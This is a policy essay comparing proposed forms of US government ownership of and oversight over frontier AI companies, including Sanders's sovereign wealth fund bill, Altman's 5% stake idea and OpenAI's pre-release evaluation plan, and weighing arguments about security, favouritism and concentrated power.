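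The government would get half of every class of stock. Read literally, that includes the shares that OpenAI's nonprofit uses to appoint OpenAI's directors and the shares that Anthropic's trust uses to elect some of Anthropic's directors. Both companies created these shares to limit investors' power, and the nonprofit and the trust would have to share their power to choose directors with the state.

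A new seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and appoint as many directors to each board as the shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful and push for those it thought beneficial. With exactly half the votes, it could block anything that needed a majority. It would usually win other votes too, because the remaining shareholders would seldom all vote the same way.

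The bill doesn't list outside deals that need consent. Government directors would influence only the contracts that reached the board, which might include a $900 million data centre but not a hospital's subscription. But the bill also restricts outside relationships directly. Within 90 days, an AI company would have to leave any joint venture with a company outside the industry, and no business with other activities could hold an AI company. Google would have to separate its AI work from its other businesses. Amazon might have to give up its stake in Anthropic, although the bill doesn't define how large a stake counts as holding a company.

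Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it in committee in mid-August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. But unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and President Trump could veto it if it passed.

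OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed giving the US government a much smaller stake of 5%. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported on 2 July that the company was in early talks about it. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking by the autumn, the stake would be worth $70 billion. A 5% shareholder couldn't block a partnership on its own, even if its shares carried votes. The plan would therefore share wealth without adding much oversight, unless the two sides also agreed on a veto.

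Altman says he wants Americans to share in AI's future gains. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a speaker suggested that Altman might also want to befriend Trump or win government contracts. These motives are compatible, and a company could offer shares partly to get gentler treatment from the government.

Altman suggested that other labs follow his example, but Microsoft and Meta reportedly showed little interest, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Anthropic had held no such talks by July. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in the autumn that Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked him about stakes in the two companies.

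### An evaluator without a veto

OpenAI has also published a plan for oversight without government shareholding, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026). The company asks Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent and give it funding, expert staff and access to classified computers. Once the center was ready, developers would have to let it evaluate their most capable models before public release.

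The Center would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response to them. If the Center missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. This is a consultation right, and the duty to publish makes it stronger than most, because a developer that ignored a warning would have to explain itself in public. The deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but it also means Congress could make the process meaningless by underfunding the Center.

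The plan barely covers external commitments. A compute contract in the Gulf or a foreign investment would not trigger an evaluation. Labs could still share models with trusted testers before or during the Center's review, which conflicts with the White House's September request about the British institute. OpenAI asked for tighter export controls on chips but did not ask Congress to limit the licensing power that Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days later.

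OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. The June plan remains a company's proposal, and OpenAI's position has since changed. In an essay on 4 November, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, powers the June plan would not have given the Center. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned OpenAI's support for stronger standards, according to Jolyen. In 2024 the company opposed a California bill that required developers to be able to shut down their models.

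| Proposal | What gives the government its say | What triggers it | Who decides | Does it reach outside deals? | Forecast or recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Katzke | A changing mix of contracts, licences, rules and shares | Growing security fears | Depends on the power used | Yes, up to approval of customers | Forecast |
| Aschenbrenner | A partnership with the labs | The approach of superintelligence | National security officials, working with the labs | Yes, including which allies take part | Both |
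| *AI 2027* | An expanded government contract | A leaked warning about a model | A committee of officials and executives | Mainly covers the company's own use of its model | Forecast |
| Sanders | Half the shares, taken by law | A shareholder or board vote | A federal commission and the directors it names | Yes, through the board and a ban on some ventures | Recommendation; a bill |
| Altman | A 5% stake, by agreement | Nothing announced | Not announced | Only if the parties add a veto | Recommendation; early talks |
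| OpenAI's blueprint | A new law | Public release of a top model | The developer, after an evaluation | Barely | Recommendation; not law |

### Why a state might want a say

The security argument is partly that officials may know things a lab cannot discover by itself, such as secret evidence that its Gulf supplier works with Chinese intelligence. Requiring the lab to notify the government before signing a deal would be enough if the lab then heeded a warning. A veto matters when the lab would sign anyway, perhaps because it would profit while other people suffered most of the harm.

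Supporters also appeal to democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a lab. OpenAI writes that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of Trump's stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Those benefits depend on whether the public can see how officials use their influence. Voters could hardly judge Lutnick's phone call about Granite City until journalists reported it.

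Companies may also conduct their own foreign policy. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right, but he was an unelected businessman making a decision about someone else's war. A lab that gives one country a powerful cyber model months before its neighbour could have a similar influence. This is a good argument for giving officials a say over foreign governments' access to models, but a much weaker one for having them review ordinary sales to foreign companies.

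### Favours, rivals and foreign customers

Critics fear that officials would use the same powers to reward friends. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a company with government directors could ask them for rules that keep new competitors out, and might have an advantage in winning public contracts. NetChoice, a technology trade group, thinks officials with a stake would also press labs to change what their models tell people. The Pentagon punished Anthropic without owning any shares, so a ban on stakes would not remove this risk.

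American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that Sanders's bill would put government directors with the same goals on every large lab's board, even though American competition law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two rivals. The bill bans the commission from coordinating competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce that ban.

If the ban did work, it could also stop the commission from using its votes to arrange a joint pause in training, even though the government would own half the industry. Voting its shares for a three-month pause at every lab, for example, would coordinate the companies, which the bill seems to forbid. The labs can't safely agree on such a pause themselves.

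Other critics worry that oversight would slow developers down. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argued in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking first, because society never sees the ideas that a cautious regulator discourages. The former AI czar David Sacks had a similar worry about bureaucracy. Their argument is strongest against requiring consent for routine deals and weaker against the review OpenAI proposed, because the law would set a deadline for the review and a lab could plan around it.

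Approval requirements can also make foreign customers distrust a product. A French bank that lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June has a reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve, especially one it can run on its own computers. American officials may then have less influence over the bank than before they used their power. A narrow, published list of triggers would reassure such a customer, though probably not completely.

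### Would the state go easy on its own company?

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports small public stakes but warns that a government could become a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. Such a government might hesitate to restrain a company in which it holds a financial stake.

Chip exports suggest that revenue may influence the government's security decisions. According to Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism*, the administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them in August in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it cleared a much more powerful chip for approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. However, the government owned no part of Nvidia, and some officials had strategic reasons for wanting China to depend on American chips. The case shows that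 officials were willing to combine security decisions with revenue, but not that the money changed their minds.

Evidence from older industries is more systematic. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how US public and private organisations complied with federal clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalised. But these were mostly local utilities and similar bodies under full public ownership, which is very different from a 5% holding in a private lab.

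General Motors is a closer match in one respect, because the US government took about 61% of the company in 2009 while also regulating its cars. In 2007, when the government held no shares, federal safety officials decided against a formal investigation of airbags that had failed to open, a fault later traced to GM's ignition switches. The same agency made the same decision in 2010, so the 2010 decision is not clear evidence that ownership made the government more lenient.

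The size of the stake matters a great deal. The federal government already shares in a lab's success by taking $21 in corporate tax from every $100 of profit. A 5% stake would raise its total share to about $25, and a 50% stake would raise it to $60.50. If a safety order cut the value of a $1.4 trillion lab by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose $7 billion on paper, or about 0.1% of what it spends in a year. It would be odd to ignore a serious danger to avoid that loss, although a president who had boasted about the investment might still be embarrassed.

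Sanders's fund would create a much stronger temptation. His office expects it to be worth $7 trillion, according to its announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion. If Congress paid that out in cash, each American would get about $1,000. The bill also bars payments that would force the fund to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from company dividends. An official who paused a profitable model would therefore risk reducing a payment that millions of voters expected.

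The claim is weak for a stake like Altman's and much more convincing for a large fund that sends people money. Even a small stake could still distort how the government treats companies. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, each order against Anthropic would raise the suspicion that officials were helping the government's investment.

### Power in one office

Giving the government a say over AI companies could also make a president or a small group of officials too powerful. In the more hopeful of *AI 2027*'s two endings, humans keep control of superintelligent AI, but that control belongs to a small committee of executives and officials. Aschenbrenner trusted a military-style chain of command more than a start-up's board. That preference is reasonable for guarding secrets, but a chain of command makes it easier for the person at the top to use the technology against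 political opponents.

Sanders's bill is meant to prevent this. The president would choose commissioners from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and at most four of the seven could come from one party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They would also have to publish their votes at least quarterly, a duty U.S. Steel's charter does not place on Trump.

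The commissioners' protection against removal may not survive a court challenge. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a similarly worded protection for an agency with a single head. The Court left more room for such protections at commissions with several members, but less if those commissions have substantial executive power. If a court struck down the bill's protection, a president could replace the commissioners and gain half the votes in every large American AI company. That is far more power than any existing golden share confers.

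Kalash would put any government stake in a separate public fund with limited voting rights, and keep the fund's managers separate from the officials who regulate the companies. This would make it harder for a president to give the companies orders, while still letting the government profit when the companies did well.

The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* proposes that Congress reject government stakes and limit how agencies use procurement, export controls and informal pressure to favor particular companies. Limiting agencies comes closer to addressing the source of the trouble in 2026 than rejecting stakes does, since neither the June export order nor the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic involved shares. It is also harder to write into law, because Congress would have to leave officials enough power to stop a real diversion of model weights without letting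 them use a false claim of diversion to justify intervening.

OpenAI's plan includes no veto, but the Center's director might report to the Commerce Secretary. If so, a developer that rejected the Center's advice would still have reason to fear an export order. Congress could reduce that pressure by moving the Center out of the Commerce Department or by requiring another agency to approve such orders.

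Officials may also keep their powers long after the original reason for them is gone. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) argues that the government's current stakes differ from past bailouts because it has no plan to sell them. The government sold its last GM shares in December 2013, less than five years after taking a majority stake in the company. Sanders's bill sets no date for selling the shares it would collect.
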